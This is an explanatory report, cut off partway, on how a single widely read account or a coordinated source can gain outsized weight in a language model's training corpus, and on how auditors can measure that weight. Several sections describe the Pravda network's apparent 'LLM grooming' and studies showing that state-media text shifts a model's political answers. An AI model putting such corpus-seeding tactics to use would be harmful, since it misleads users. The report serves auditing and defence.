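# When one account dominates a model's training corpus through reach rather than volume

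## What it means for one account to dominate through reach

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, its training corpus. Much of that writing comes from the public web, where a few writers get most of the attention. In this report, an account is one identifiable source of text, such as a social media user, a columnist or an outlet that speaks with one voice. An account that posts a few hundred times a year adds very little to the corpus directly, but millions of people may like its posts, paste them elsewhere, quote them in articles and argue about them for weeks. The model learns from the text this produces too, so the account could shape the model far more than its own word count suggests.

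It is hard to establish whether one account has dominated a particular model's training corpus through reach. Most published experiments vary the popularity of posts, how often a name appears in a corpus, or the presence of a coordinated source such as state media. They do not vary the reach of a single account, so much of the evidence is indirect.

### How a model gets its training text

Developers start by collecting raw text, often from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, with another 3 to 5 billion added each month. The sample is skewed because the crawler gives priority to pages on domains that other sites often link to, as the Mozilla Foundation points out. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab also found, in *Pravda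 in the pipeline* (2026), that the crawler does not run JavaScript, so sites that use it to load their articles are archived without the article text.

Developers next filter the text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a model that learned from 20.7 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), describes a typical sequence. The developers use software to strip out menus and other clutter, rules to block malicious sites and discard text in unwanted languages, and other language models to assess the quality of what remains. Along the way they deduplicate the text, removing exact or near copies. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), deduplication removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly because several of the source datasets derive from Common Crawl and overlap. By contrast, *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run designed so outsiders can audit it, relied on cleaning that others had already done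 and left the overlap between two large web datasets in place.

The developers then decide how much of each source the model will see. Albalak and colleagues describe every selection method as a utility function, which scores each piece of text, and a selection mechanism, which turns the score into a decision. The decision can be a yes or no, or a whole number of times to include the text, where zero drops it and anything above one repeats it.

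In pretraining, the model predicts each token in the resulting stream and adjusts its internal parameters to make the actual token more likely. A text that appears twice adjusts them twice. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant through instruction tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. These later stages can hide what the model learned in pretraining, so DFRLab used a base model when it looked for traces of propaganda.

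### Volume, reach and training weight

An account's volume is the amount of text it wrote, in tokens or posts. Its reach is how widely other people see, endorse, copy, quote and discuss that text. This report uses the nonstandard term "own share" for the fraction of the corpus that the account wrote, before any weighting. Derived text is what other people write when they copy, quote, paraphrase or discuss the account.

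Training weight is the share of a model's training data, after selection and repetition, that comes from a given text or group of texts. It equals the length of each text times the number of times the training run uses it, summed over the group and divided by the same sum for all the training text. An auditor will want this figure both for the account's own posts and for those posts together with the derived text. The combined figure is much harder to determine, because someone has to decide how much of a 2,000-word article counts as derived from the one post it quotes.

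In an invented example, a corpus holds 1,000,000 posts of equal length, and account A wrote 100 of them, so its share of the text is 0.01%. The corpus also records 20 million engagements (such as likes, reposts, replies, quotes and views), and A's posts drew 1 million of them, or 5%. A's training weight is a separate quantity, which depends on how the developers used the engagement figures and on how many of the other 999,900 posts repeat what A wrote or discuss A.

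### Four routes from reach to weight

Popularity can decide whether a post enters the corpus at all. Common Crawl prioritizes well-linked domains, so popularity affects the corpus before any developer has made a choice. A developer who collects social media posts could also drop those with fewer likes than some threshold. If A's 100 posts all clear the threshold and most posts by obscure accounts do not, A's share of the remaining text rises even though A has written nothing more.

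The model may also see a popular post more often during training. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes "quality-aware upsampling", which deliberately increases the model's exposure to text that its developers value highly. This helps A only if the quality score happens to favor text that many people have endorsed. Some training runs rule out such repetition. The developers of *OPEN-1B* weighted each source by its size on disk and stopped after 0.89 of a pass through each one, so the model saw no document twice.

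People also repost A's text, paste it into forums and quote it in articles, and each copy can enter the corpus as a separate document. Deduplication is the main obstacle to this, and its effect depends on what it compares. JoyAI-LLM Flash and Ruyi2 both use MinHash, which estimates how similar two whole documents are. It should catch a bare repost, but it will usually miss two sentences of A's inside a long commentary. Ruyi2 adds a method that looks for identical passages within otherwise different documents, which would catch longer quotations.

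Deduplication catches copies of A's posts more easily than discussion of them, because people who paraphrase, report on or mock A use their own words. For a famous account, this discussion could well be the largest contribution to the corpus, though nobody has measured it for a single account. Its effect is also the most ambiguous, since a model trained on ten thousand rebuttals of one post would learn a good deal about A but would not necessarily learn to agree with A.

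### The Pravda network as a contrast

Public worry about one source steering chatbots has mostly concerned volume. The usual example is nearly the opposite of account A. It is the Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically republish pro-Kremlin material. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the American Sunlight Project counted the output of ten of the network's 97 sites over 48 hours and extrapolated to more than 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in two days of January 2025 but had received only 955 visits in the whole previous month. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites were also so awkward to use that the American Sunlight Project concluded that their most likely intended audience was automated, including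 the crawlers that gather text for language models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming".

Researchers disagree about whether the tactic works. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the ratings company NewsGuard, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. A peer-reviewed reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not released its full set of prompts and had counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The reply also reported an April 2025 test in which four chatbots gave 416 answers to 13 prompts. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site. Almost all of those references came in answers to very specific questions about matters that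 reputable outlets had not covered, known as data voids.

A much larger audit supports the same conclusion. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated questions automatically from documented propaganda and news items, and found far lower rates of propaganda than the early small samples had suggested. According to their article for a general audience, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), five models produced nearly 90,000 responses to 6,000 questions, and fewer than 10% of the answers aligned with Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from those narratives.

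The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) found in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. But GDI built its questions from known data voids and counted a claim as repeated even if the model added a warning. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%.

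These results conflict less than they appear to, because the headline rates depend heavily on which questions the auditors asked. The low rates are more credible for ordinary questions about the war, but the risk is real for obscure claims that only Kremlin-aligned sites have covered. The results are weak evidence about training weight, however, because GDI's models searched the web as they answered, the data-void explanation is also largely about search, and none of the audits changed a model's training data.

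There is less evidence about the effect on training. DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier, but this is still a tiny number compared with the roughly 2 billion items in each monthly release. DFRLab expects the pages to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It could not test this because the open base model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a training cutoff of December 2023, and most of the Pravda pages are newer.

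Tests with older propaganda gave mixed results. DFRLab gave the model the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The same method recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The contrast may mean that repetition of one text matters more than a large number of different texts, but it rests on only two cases, and Meta's filters may have removed the second site.

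A developer can reduce volume by excluding known domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, put the Pravda network's domains on its list of sites to exclude. Such a list misses derived text on other sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025) found 919 outside sites that had linked to Pravda articles over a year. It reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English, and 81% of those pages treated the article as a credible source. Earlier, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) had reported that Wikipedia and X users often cited the network's sites as sources, and that links to them had grown exponentially since February 2022. A page that links to an article may repeat little of its text, but even an operation built on volume has gained some reach, and blocking its domains does not remove it.

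### When an account dominates

The useful definition of domination is causal. An account dominates a model on some set of questions if the model's answers or manner change measurably when the account's training weight changes and the rest of the training stays the same. A large share of the corpus, or even a large training weight, is not enough. If A's posts repeat what everyone else says, a developer could delete all of them and the model would answer just as before. Memorization is not enough either. Llama could recite the RT article, but DFRLab did not show that the article had changed the model's answers to questions about biolabs.

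The closest thing to a worked example is a study of Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, for five-word sequences shared with media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, but among those that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%. A source can therefore make up a small share of a corpus but supply much of its text on one subject, so it makes sense to measure an account's weight topic by topic.

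Waight and colleagues then increased the weight of state-coordinated text by giving an existing model, Llama-2-13b, further pretraining on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time (50% would have meant no effect). This is good evidence that the text can shift a model's answers, but weaker evidence of how far the text already in a corpus has shifted them, since training on documents together at the end differs from training on the same documents scattered through trillions of tokens. State media is also many outlets under common direction rather than one account. Anyone who adapts the design to account A should also train a comparison model on an equal amount of text by other people on the same topics, because extra training on almost anything will shift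 a model a little.

An audit starts with less expensive checks and works toward that causal test. The auditor reads any selection rules the developer has published and counts the account's posts, copies and mentions in the corpus. With live search and any hidden instructions switched off, the auditor then tests whether the model can complete the account's texts, asserts its claims and has picked up its manner. Influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if a given text had more or less weight in training, can help trace particular answers to particular texts. Retraining without the account is the most direct test and usually the most expensive. If the account does dominate, the developer can reduce its weight and run the tests again.

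## How selection rules turn popularity into training weight

Developers seldom list popularity among their selection criteria, but it usually enters through the way they define quality. Popularity may determine which pages a crawler visits first, which posts have enough votes to be included, which examples teach a classifier what good text looks like, or how large a multiplier sets how often the model sees a source. An auditor who finds such a signal needs to know what it applies to, because votes on a post, stars on a software project and links to a website benefit different people. The auditor also needs to know whether the signal only determines which text is included or also how many times the model sees it.

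### Reddit votes and the first quality filters

The best-known popularity rule comes from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI trained the model on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down. It kept a page only if the post linking to it had at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). In the notes to the model's code repository, *gpt-2*, OpenAI called karma "a heuristic indicator for whether other users found the link interesting".

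This rule had a low threshold and no multiplier, so a link with 30,000 karma gave a page no more weight than a link with 3. The karma also belonged to the Reddit post, so a writer's following elsewhere helped only if Reddit users linked to the writer's pages.

The resulting corpus was still concentrated. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) analyzed OpenWebText, an open replica of WebText, because the original is unavailable. Of its 311,000 domains, 1% supplied 75% of the documents, and large British and American news outlets were among the most common. But no single domain supplied more than about 1.5% of the documents, and the ten largest together supplied under 11%. The rule favored well-read outlets as a group far more than any one of them. These counts also mix volume with reach, since the BBC publishes many more pages than a blogger does and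 each page is another chance to be included.

OpenAI gave the same kind of text much more weight in GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that an expanded version of WebText held 19 billion tokens, about 4% of the available text, but made up 22% of the training mix. Training went through that text 2.9 times on average, but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text even once. This is an unusually clear case of a developer turning Reddit votes into repetition, because OpenAI published the numbers.

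Reddit votes also influenced which Common Crawl pages OpenAI favored, including pages that no Reddit user had ever linked to. OpenAI trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort text from examples, to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from raw Common Crawl pages, and then favored the Common Crawl pages that most resembled those sources.

To find out what such a filter rewards, Gururangan and colleagues built a replica, a logistic regression that adds up evidence from a document's words and short word sequences to estimate the probability that it is "high quality". They trained it on 80 million words each from OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a large collection of books, against 240 million words of Common Crawl, and it classified 91.7% of held-out documents correctly. They then scored articles from a set of 910,000 published by 1,410 US high school newspapers, whose schools they could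 match to census data about the surrounding area.

Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores, but each effect was modest. Scores were about one percentage point higher when local home values doubled or school size quadrupled, and all the school and area characteristics together explained only about 14% of the variation between newspapers. Subject and style mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Articles scored 9 points higher when their length doubled, and 5 points lower if they used "I", "we" or "you". Accuracy did not seem to matter, since Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between news outlets rated high and low for factual reliability.

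These results suggest that a filter of this type could reduce a famous social media account's own share of the training data while giving more weight to text about it. The filter would give low scores to short first-person posts and a high score to a long third-person article about a politician's latest post. This extrapolates from student journalism, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalize to social media. An auditor with access to a developer's classifier should therefore test it on the account's posts and a sample of articles about them.

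### Upvoted answers and starred code

Newer filters still learn partly from votes. DataComp-LM (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is an open platform for testing ways to build a training corpus. Its standard classifier learned to tell good text from ordinary web text. The examples of good text were instructions with answers, many of them machine-written, and high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. DataComp-LM scored every document in its web collection with this classifier and kept roughly the top tenth.

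The DataComp-LM pipeline contains no like or follower counts, because votes only determined which examples trained its classifier. The classifier scores a new document by its wording, not its popularity, so an account with ten million followers gains only if its text resembles a well-received explanation, and an obscure teacher who writes that way gains just as much. An auditor should therefore trace each classifier back to its training examples and find out who voted on them, but should not assume that a classifier trained on popular text will select popular authors.

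Developers of code models have tried a more direct rule. Users of GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, can give a project a star, which works much like a bookmark or a like. In *SantaCoder* (2023), Ben Allal, Li and colleagues trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on code and tested several filters, one of which kept only files from projects with at least five stars. The model trained with that filter did worse on almost all their benchmarks. This may be because stars go to a whole project, which can be popular for being useful or well publicized whatever the quality of a given file, or because the filter discarded a lot of varied code. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but it shows that developers who have popularity data may have a good reason not to use it.

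### Links as votes

A link to a website is an older kind of endorsement. Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality to decide which well-linked domains get priority. To score a domain, it takes each other domain that links to it, directly or through others, divides 1 by the number of links on the shortest route, and adds up the results. A domain scores highly if readers can reach it in one or two clicks from much of the web.

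The score applies to the whole domain, so this rule cannot favor account A over an unknown user of the same social network, though it can favor a columnist at a newspaper with a well-linked site over a columnist who writes on a personal blog. It also favors derived text, since major outlets that report on A tend to have high scores.

Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, tested whether a developer should use link scores again after the crawl, to decide which documents to train on. Their method, WebGraphMix, starts from Common Crawl's map of links between hosts (a host is roughly one website), which contains 13.9 million hosts and 439.6 million links. Each document inherits the score of its host. They concentrated on two scores, and the more successful one was betweenness centrality:

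c_B(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from host s to host t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through host v. The sum runs over all pairs of other hosts. A host scores highly if it connects parts of the web that would otherwise be far apart. Facebook, Google and YouTube are near the top, and a small site with one person's creative writing is near the bottom.

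The other score is Katz centrality, which is higher for hosts that have links with other high-scoring hosts:

c_K(i) = η Σ A_ij c_K(j) + τ

The sum runs over all hosts j. A_ij records whether hosts i and j are linked, τ gives every host a small starting score, and η reduces the contribution of more distant hosts. η has to be smaller than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix, or the scores would grow without limit.

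Badoni and colleagues then built training sets of fixed size, taking a fraction α of the documents from the most central hosts and the rest from the most peripheral ones. They varied α from 0 to 1. The models at the scale they call 400M had 412 million parameters and were trained on 8.2 billion tokens, while those at the 1B scale had 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 28 billion tokens. The researchers tested each model on 23 tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension and symbolic reasoning. The main results at the 1B scale were as follows.

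| How documents were selected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Central hosts only (Katz) | 39.2% |
| Central hosts only (betweenness) | 39.4% |
| PageRank-style score | 39.6% |
| Uniform sampling | 39.8% |
| Peripheral hosts only (betweenness) | 40.0% |
| Peripheral hosts only (Katz) | 40.5% |
| 1:1 mix of central and peripheral (betweenness) | 41.4% |
| DataComp-LM quality classifier only | 42.3% |
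| 1:1 mix combined with quality classifier | 43.8% |

PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, comes closest to ranking websites by popularity alone. Badoni and colleagues tested eigenvector centrality, a substitute that requires less computation, and found no gain over uniform sampling. They note that the DataComp-LM team had found the same for PageRank itself. Training only on the best-connected hosts gave slightly worse results than ignoring links. Selecting these hosts by Katz score raised symbolic reasoning by 1.4 points but lowered reading comprehension by 2.4 points. Training on peripheral hosts improved factual knowledge more.

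The advantage of the 1:1 mix is less certain than the table suggests. It was the best of six mixtures compared on the same 23 tasks, and at the 400M scale the best mixture beat uniform sampling by only 0.1 points (32.6% against 32.5%). Badoni and colleagues think larger models can make better use of both kinds of host. That may be right, but two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

It is also unclear how much of the 43.8% result's 1.5-point improvement over the quality classifier alone came from links. To combine centrality with quality, the researchers rescaled each score s to exp(s − max s), which puts it between 0 and 1. For the central half of the mix, they multiplied centrality by quality and took the documents with the highest products. For the peripheral half, they divided centrality by quality and took the documents with the lowest results. But the highest betweenness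 score is about 0.2 and most hosts score below 0.00001, so if the researchers applied the formula as written, nearly every host would have the same rescaled centrality, about 0.82. The ranking would then depend almost entirely on the quality classifier, with a bonus for a handful of giant platforms.

For an audit, the more useful finding is that these experiments give developers no reason to concentrate training on the most prominent sites. But Badoni and colleagues measured capability and did not analyze whose voices gain weight under any of the mixtures. A mix that takes half its text from the most central hosts could favor large platforms and their most quoted users even if the other half comes from hobby sites, and benchmark scores would not reveal it.

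### Account A under four rules

How much popularity adds to an account's training weight depends on the selection rule. As an example, we can use the invented corpus from the previous section, in which account A wrote 100 of the 1,000,000 posts and drew 1 million of the 20 million engagements. Suppose that each of A's posts drew 10,000 engagements and that 9,900 posts by other people drew 1,000 each. The remaining 990,000 posts share the other 9.1 million engagements evenly, or about 9.2 each.

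Under uniform sampling, every post is equally likely to be selected, so A's training weight equals its share of posts, 100 in 1,000,000. Under a cut-off, the developer drops every post with fewer than 500 engagements and treats the rest equally. That leaves 10,000 posts, of which A wrote 100.

Under proportional weighting, each post appears in training in proportion to its engagements, so A's share is 1 million out of 20 million, or 5%. Under square-root weighting, a post with 100 times the engagements gets only 10 times the weight. A's posts have a weight of 100 each, or 10,000 in total. The 9,900 fairly popular posts have about 31.6 each, or 313,000 in total, and the 990,000 obscure ones have about 3.03 each, or 3,001,500 in total. A's share is therefore 10,000 out of roughly 3,324,600, or about 0.3%.

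The table also shows how often the model would see each post if the developer trained on 1,000,000 posts in total, counting repeats.

| Rule | A's training weight | Times the model sees each of A's posts | Times it sees an obscure post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.01% | 1 | 1 |
| Cut-off at 500 engagements | 1% | 100 | 0 |
| Square-root weighting | 0.30% | 30 | 0.9 |
| Proportional weighting | 5% | 500 | 0.5 |

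A simple cut-off treats A's posts the same as posts with a tenth of the engagement, but it still gives A more than three times the weight that square-root weighting does, because it removes 99% of the corpus. The result depends heavily on the threshold. A cut-off of 5 would remove nothing and leave A at 0.01%, while a cut-off of 1,001 would leave only A. An auditor therefore learns little from a statement that a developer "removed low-engagement posts" unless it also gives the threshold and the distribution of engagement around it.

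Uniform, square-root and proportional weighting all set a post's weight to its engagement raised to a power p, which is 0 for uniform, 0.5 for square-root and 1 for proportional weighting. With p = 2, A's 100 posts would make up half of all training weight. A developer can limit such an account by choosing a smaller power or capping each account's total weight.

The number of repeats matters separately from A's share. If the developer applied the cut-off and trained on the surviving 10,000 posts only once, A would still have 1% of the weight, but none of its posts would be repeated. In a real pretraining run, social media posts would be only part of the mix, so A's share of the whole would be smaller. All these figures leave out derived text.

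The example's distribution, in which 1% of posts draw about 55% of engagements, is invented but not obviously too extreme. *Who Says What to Whom on Twitter* (Wu, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) found that about half of the links that users received on Twitter came from some 20,000 elite accounts, less than 0.05% of all users. The study predates Twitter's ranking of posts by algorithm, so its figures should not be used to describe the platform today. It also counted what users received, whereas likes and replies count what they reacted to. An auditor should recalculate the concentration using data from the platform and period that the corpus covers.

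The choice of popularity metric would also affect which posts get more weight. Views depend on what a platform's recommendation system shows people, so a developer who weighted posts by views would train the model more heavily on whatever that system promotes. Weighting by replies would favor posts that start arguments, and weighting by follower count would favor everything the account posted, regardless of content.

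### What X and xAI disclose

Engagement weighting is most practical for a developer with direct access to engagement data. The obvious candidate is xAI (renamed SpacexAI by August 2026), which develops the Grok chatbot and gets posts from the social network X, formerly Twitter. xAI and X have both published statements about xAI's use of X data, but the statements cover several uses, and of these, only training can change an account's training weight.

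X tells users on its Grok help page that it may share their public data with xAI to train and fine-tune Grok and other models. X says this data includes public posts and "metadata associated with public posts (such as engagement and reposts)", along with profiles and public audio conversations. It does not explain what xAI does with any engagement figures it receives.

The phrase "top posts" appears elsewhere on the same page, where X says it may share a user's top posts, engagement and interests with xAI so that Grok can personalize its answers to that user. X lets users turn off the use of their data for personalization and for training separately, so this passage is not evidence that Grok trains on top posts in particular.

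Grok can also search public X posts while it composes an answer. xAI (2025) told users about this live search and added that a model does not access its pretraining data after training. A popular account could therefore appear in Grok's answers because a search returned its posts, which would not be evidence about the account's training weight. Grok's reported searches for its owner's views are an example of live search.

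xAI's privacy policies are less clear about the role of engagement data. In a December 2024 version, since replaced, xAI (2024) wrote that its service collects public X posts with numbers of followers, views, likes, reposts, shares and replies. A table in the same policy listed public X posts among the data xAI uses to train models, but did not list the engagement figures separately. xAI may have included those figures under public X posts, or may have used them only to rank search results.

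A later version of xAI's policy leaves the same doubt. In July 2026, the policy said that xAI's service "uses" public posts, engagement data and internet search results, according to *Public X posts and engagement data used* (2026), a page from ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms. But a product can use engagement data without training on it. xAI has since changed the policy again, and ConductAtlas has not checked whether the new version, dated October 11, 2026, still includes the clause.

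The most relevant document is the training-data summary that the EU's AI Act requires from every provider of a general-purpose AI model. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the provider must follow a template from the EU's AI Office and give a "sufficiently detailed" description of the content it used. The first version of xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated July 8, mentioned only "social media posts" among the text sources. The second version (SpacexAI, 2026), dated August 12, names X and also covers Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of the same model.

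In this second summary, SpacexAI states that it pretrained Grok 4.5 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including X posts. It says only that the domains accounting for the largest share of crawled content "may comprise" content-sharing services, with X as an example, and it doesn't give X's share of the tokens.

The summary does not make clear how SpacexAI chose among the posts. The company writes that it filtered its training data "for quality and safety" and lists quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering among its steps for public datasets, but it does not define quality. The filter could use likes, or it could be a text classifier like DataComp-LM's that does not use them. Neither version of the summary mentions engagement, so an auditor should record engagement weighting in Grok as undisclosed. The SantaCoder and PageRank results give a modest reason to doubt that a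 developer would weight posts by engagement to improve benchmark scores, but they concern code and websites, and a developer might want popular posts for other reasons, such as humor or familiarity with current events.

The auditor can also check whether the account has opted out, since SpacexAI says in the summary that it does not train on X data from users who have. An account's public posts are eligible unless its owner has changed the setting or made the account private. *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025), from Switzerland's data protection commissioner (FDPIC), reports that X introduced this opt-out on July 16, 2024, after the regulator learned that the company was already using posts to train Grok. Older models may therefore have been trained on posts from an account that later opted out. The opt-out also covers only a user's own data, so it presumably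 does not exclude what other people wrote about the account.

Other disclosure rules have not filled the gap. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a federal lawsuit in which xAI argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on openness, gave the company 0 on disclosing which of its products supplied the most usage data for training.

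An auditor who can question a developer should ask for the formula that relates a post's engagement to the number of times the model trains on it, including any cut-off. If the developer won't share it, the distribution of engagement among posts before and after selection would provide most of the same information. If the two distributions match, selection did not favor popular posts overall, though the developer could still have repeated them during training. A list of the hundred accounts with the largest training weight would be even more direct, and the developer could compute it from the final training data without revealing how its filters work.

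## Counting an account's posts, copies and mentions in a corpus

Selection rules show how an account could gain training weight, but an auditor has to search the corpus to find out whether it did. Other people will have written most of the relevant text. Suppose account A wrote 100 of 1,000,000 equally long posts, 4,000 of the other posts copy A's, and another 16,000 discuss A. If deduplication removes 3,000 of the copies, the shares, ignoring any weighting by engagement, change as follows.

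| Text | Posts before | Share before | Posts after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own posts | 100 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.01% |
| Copies | 4,000 | 0.40% | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| Discussion | 16,000 | 1.60% | 16,000 | 1.60% |
| Total | 20,100 | 2.01% | 17,100 | 1.72% |

Deduplication removes three quarters of the copies but only a seventh of the total, because most of the text connected with A is discussion. In a real corpus nobody has labeled the posts, so the auditor needs a different method for each row. Every method makes mistakes, so the auditor has to read samples to estimate its precision, the share of matches that are genuine, and its recall, the share of genuine cases that it finds.

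### Names and handles

The auditor starts by listing every name people use for the account, including former handles, the owner's real name, nicknames, common misspellings and spellings in other scripts. A handle is usually unique, but news articles often leave it out. A real name appears more often, but several people may share it.

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often people, places, organizations, artworks and products were named in the 7.4 trillion tokens of training data behind Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They took the names and aliases from Wikidata, a public database, and used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. Indexing the text took 16 large machines seven days, and the project needed about 100 terabytes of storage.

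As a substitute for counting mentions, Wikipedia pageviews can distinguish a celebrity from an unknown, but they are a weak guide to which of two celebrities takes up more of the corpus. In a sample combining the 200 people most mentioned in the corpus with the 200 least mentioned, the rank correlation between pageviews and mentions was 0.82. It was 0.56 within the most mentioned group and zero within the least mentioned.

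To estimate precision, the share of matches that refer to the account, the auditor can read 100 random matches for each alias, then multiply the raw count by that share. If 90 of the 100 are correct, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. Each corpus needs its own check because precision can vary widely between them. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten corpora for phone numbers and read 100 matches from each. Precision was 94% in one general web corpus, 66% in another and 7% in a collection of image captions.

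Recall is harder to estimate because the matches don't include the missed texts. One option is to gather a few hundred texts known to discuss the account, for example from a news archive, and count how many contain a listed alias. This still misses replies that never name the account and screenshots of its posts.

### The account's own posts

If the corpus records web addresses, the auditor can count pages from the account's own site. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) did this for state media in FineWeb, an open corpus filtered from Common Crawl, and in its multilingual version. A language model proposed addresses for each outlet, and the researchers checked them by hand. The resulting list of 1,183 addresses yielded 118 million articles.

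Searching by web address works well for an outlet or a columnist with a personal site. On a social network, the address identifies the account only if it contains the handle, and the page may include other people's replies. An address list alone can also miss most of a source's text. Waight and colleagues found only 12% of their matched state-media text on known government or news domains. The auditor should therefore search for the text of the posts too, using the account's own archive.

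An account's share of a corpus also depends on whether you count documents or tokens. In C4, a widely used web corpus, Elazar and colleagues found that nytimes.com supplied the most pages but patents.google.com the most tokens. An account that writes short posts will have a larger share of documents than of tokens, and its weight in training depends on tokens.

### Exact copies

The standard tool for finding exact copies is infini-gram (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), a search engine that counts how often any sequence of tokens (an n-gram) occurs in a corpus of trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted entries are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Two of them begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice. All the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the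 list, so the program only needs to find the first and the last. Each step halves the search range, so each search takes about 40 steps in a list of a trillion entries.

An index takes 7 bytes per token. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues built one in about two days on a single machine, and a count then took less than 20 milliseconds. Because counts from separate indexes can be added or subtracted, an auditor could index the account's own pages separately and subtract their counts from the total, which would leave the count of other people's copies.

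*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the storage needed by combining a compressed, reordered version of the text with a sample of the suffix array. The resulting index takes up 44% as much space as the corpus, but queries are slower. A short query can take 0.4 seconds, and a query of 1,000 characters can take up to 25 seconds.

The auditor has to decide how long a match must be to count as a copy. Liu and colleagues took human-written documents from outside their 360-billion-token corpus and, for each token, found the longest run of tokens immediately before it that also occurred in the corpus. The median run was six tokens, so a match of six or seven tokens is no evidence of copying.

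*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) required at least 50 matching tokens to remove a repeated passage. This threshold is too strict for short social media posts. In one of the paper's datasets, made up of single sentences from the news, 90% of the entries were shorter than 50 tokens, so even exact copies of them could not reach the threshold.

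A reasonable compromise is to search for all of a short post, or for the most unusual passage in a longer one. The auditor can test this rule on posts that the account published after the corpus was collected. Nobody could have copied those posts into the corpus, so any matches must be coincidences or come from an earlier source. If 5% of the later posts have matches, the auditor should expect a similar rate of false matches among the earlier ones.

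Exact search also misses copies with small edits. The public version of infini-gram mini is case-sensitive, according to its *API Endpoint* page, so the auditor needs to try several versions of each phrase.

### Near copies

To find copies with small changes, the auditor can use MinHash, the method many developers use for deduplication. It breaks each document into overlapping sequences of words or characters, called shingles, and estimates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets:

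J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of different shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in both together. To avoid comparing full sets, the program uses a hash function to give every shingle a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest number in each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with many hash functions and estimates the similarity as the share of them for which the smallest numbers match.

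Comparing every pair of documents would still take too long, so the program divides each document's list of numbers into B bands of R numbers. It compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band. For a pair with similarity s, the probability of this is:

P = 1 − (1 − s^R)^B

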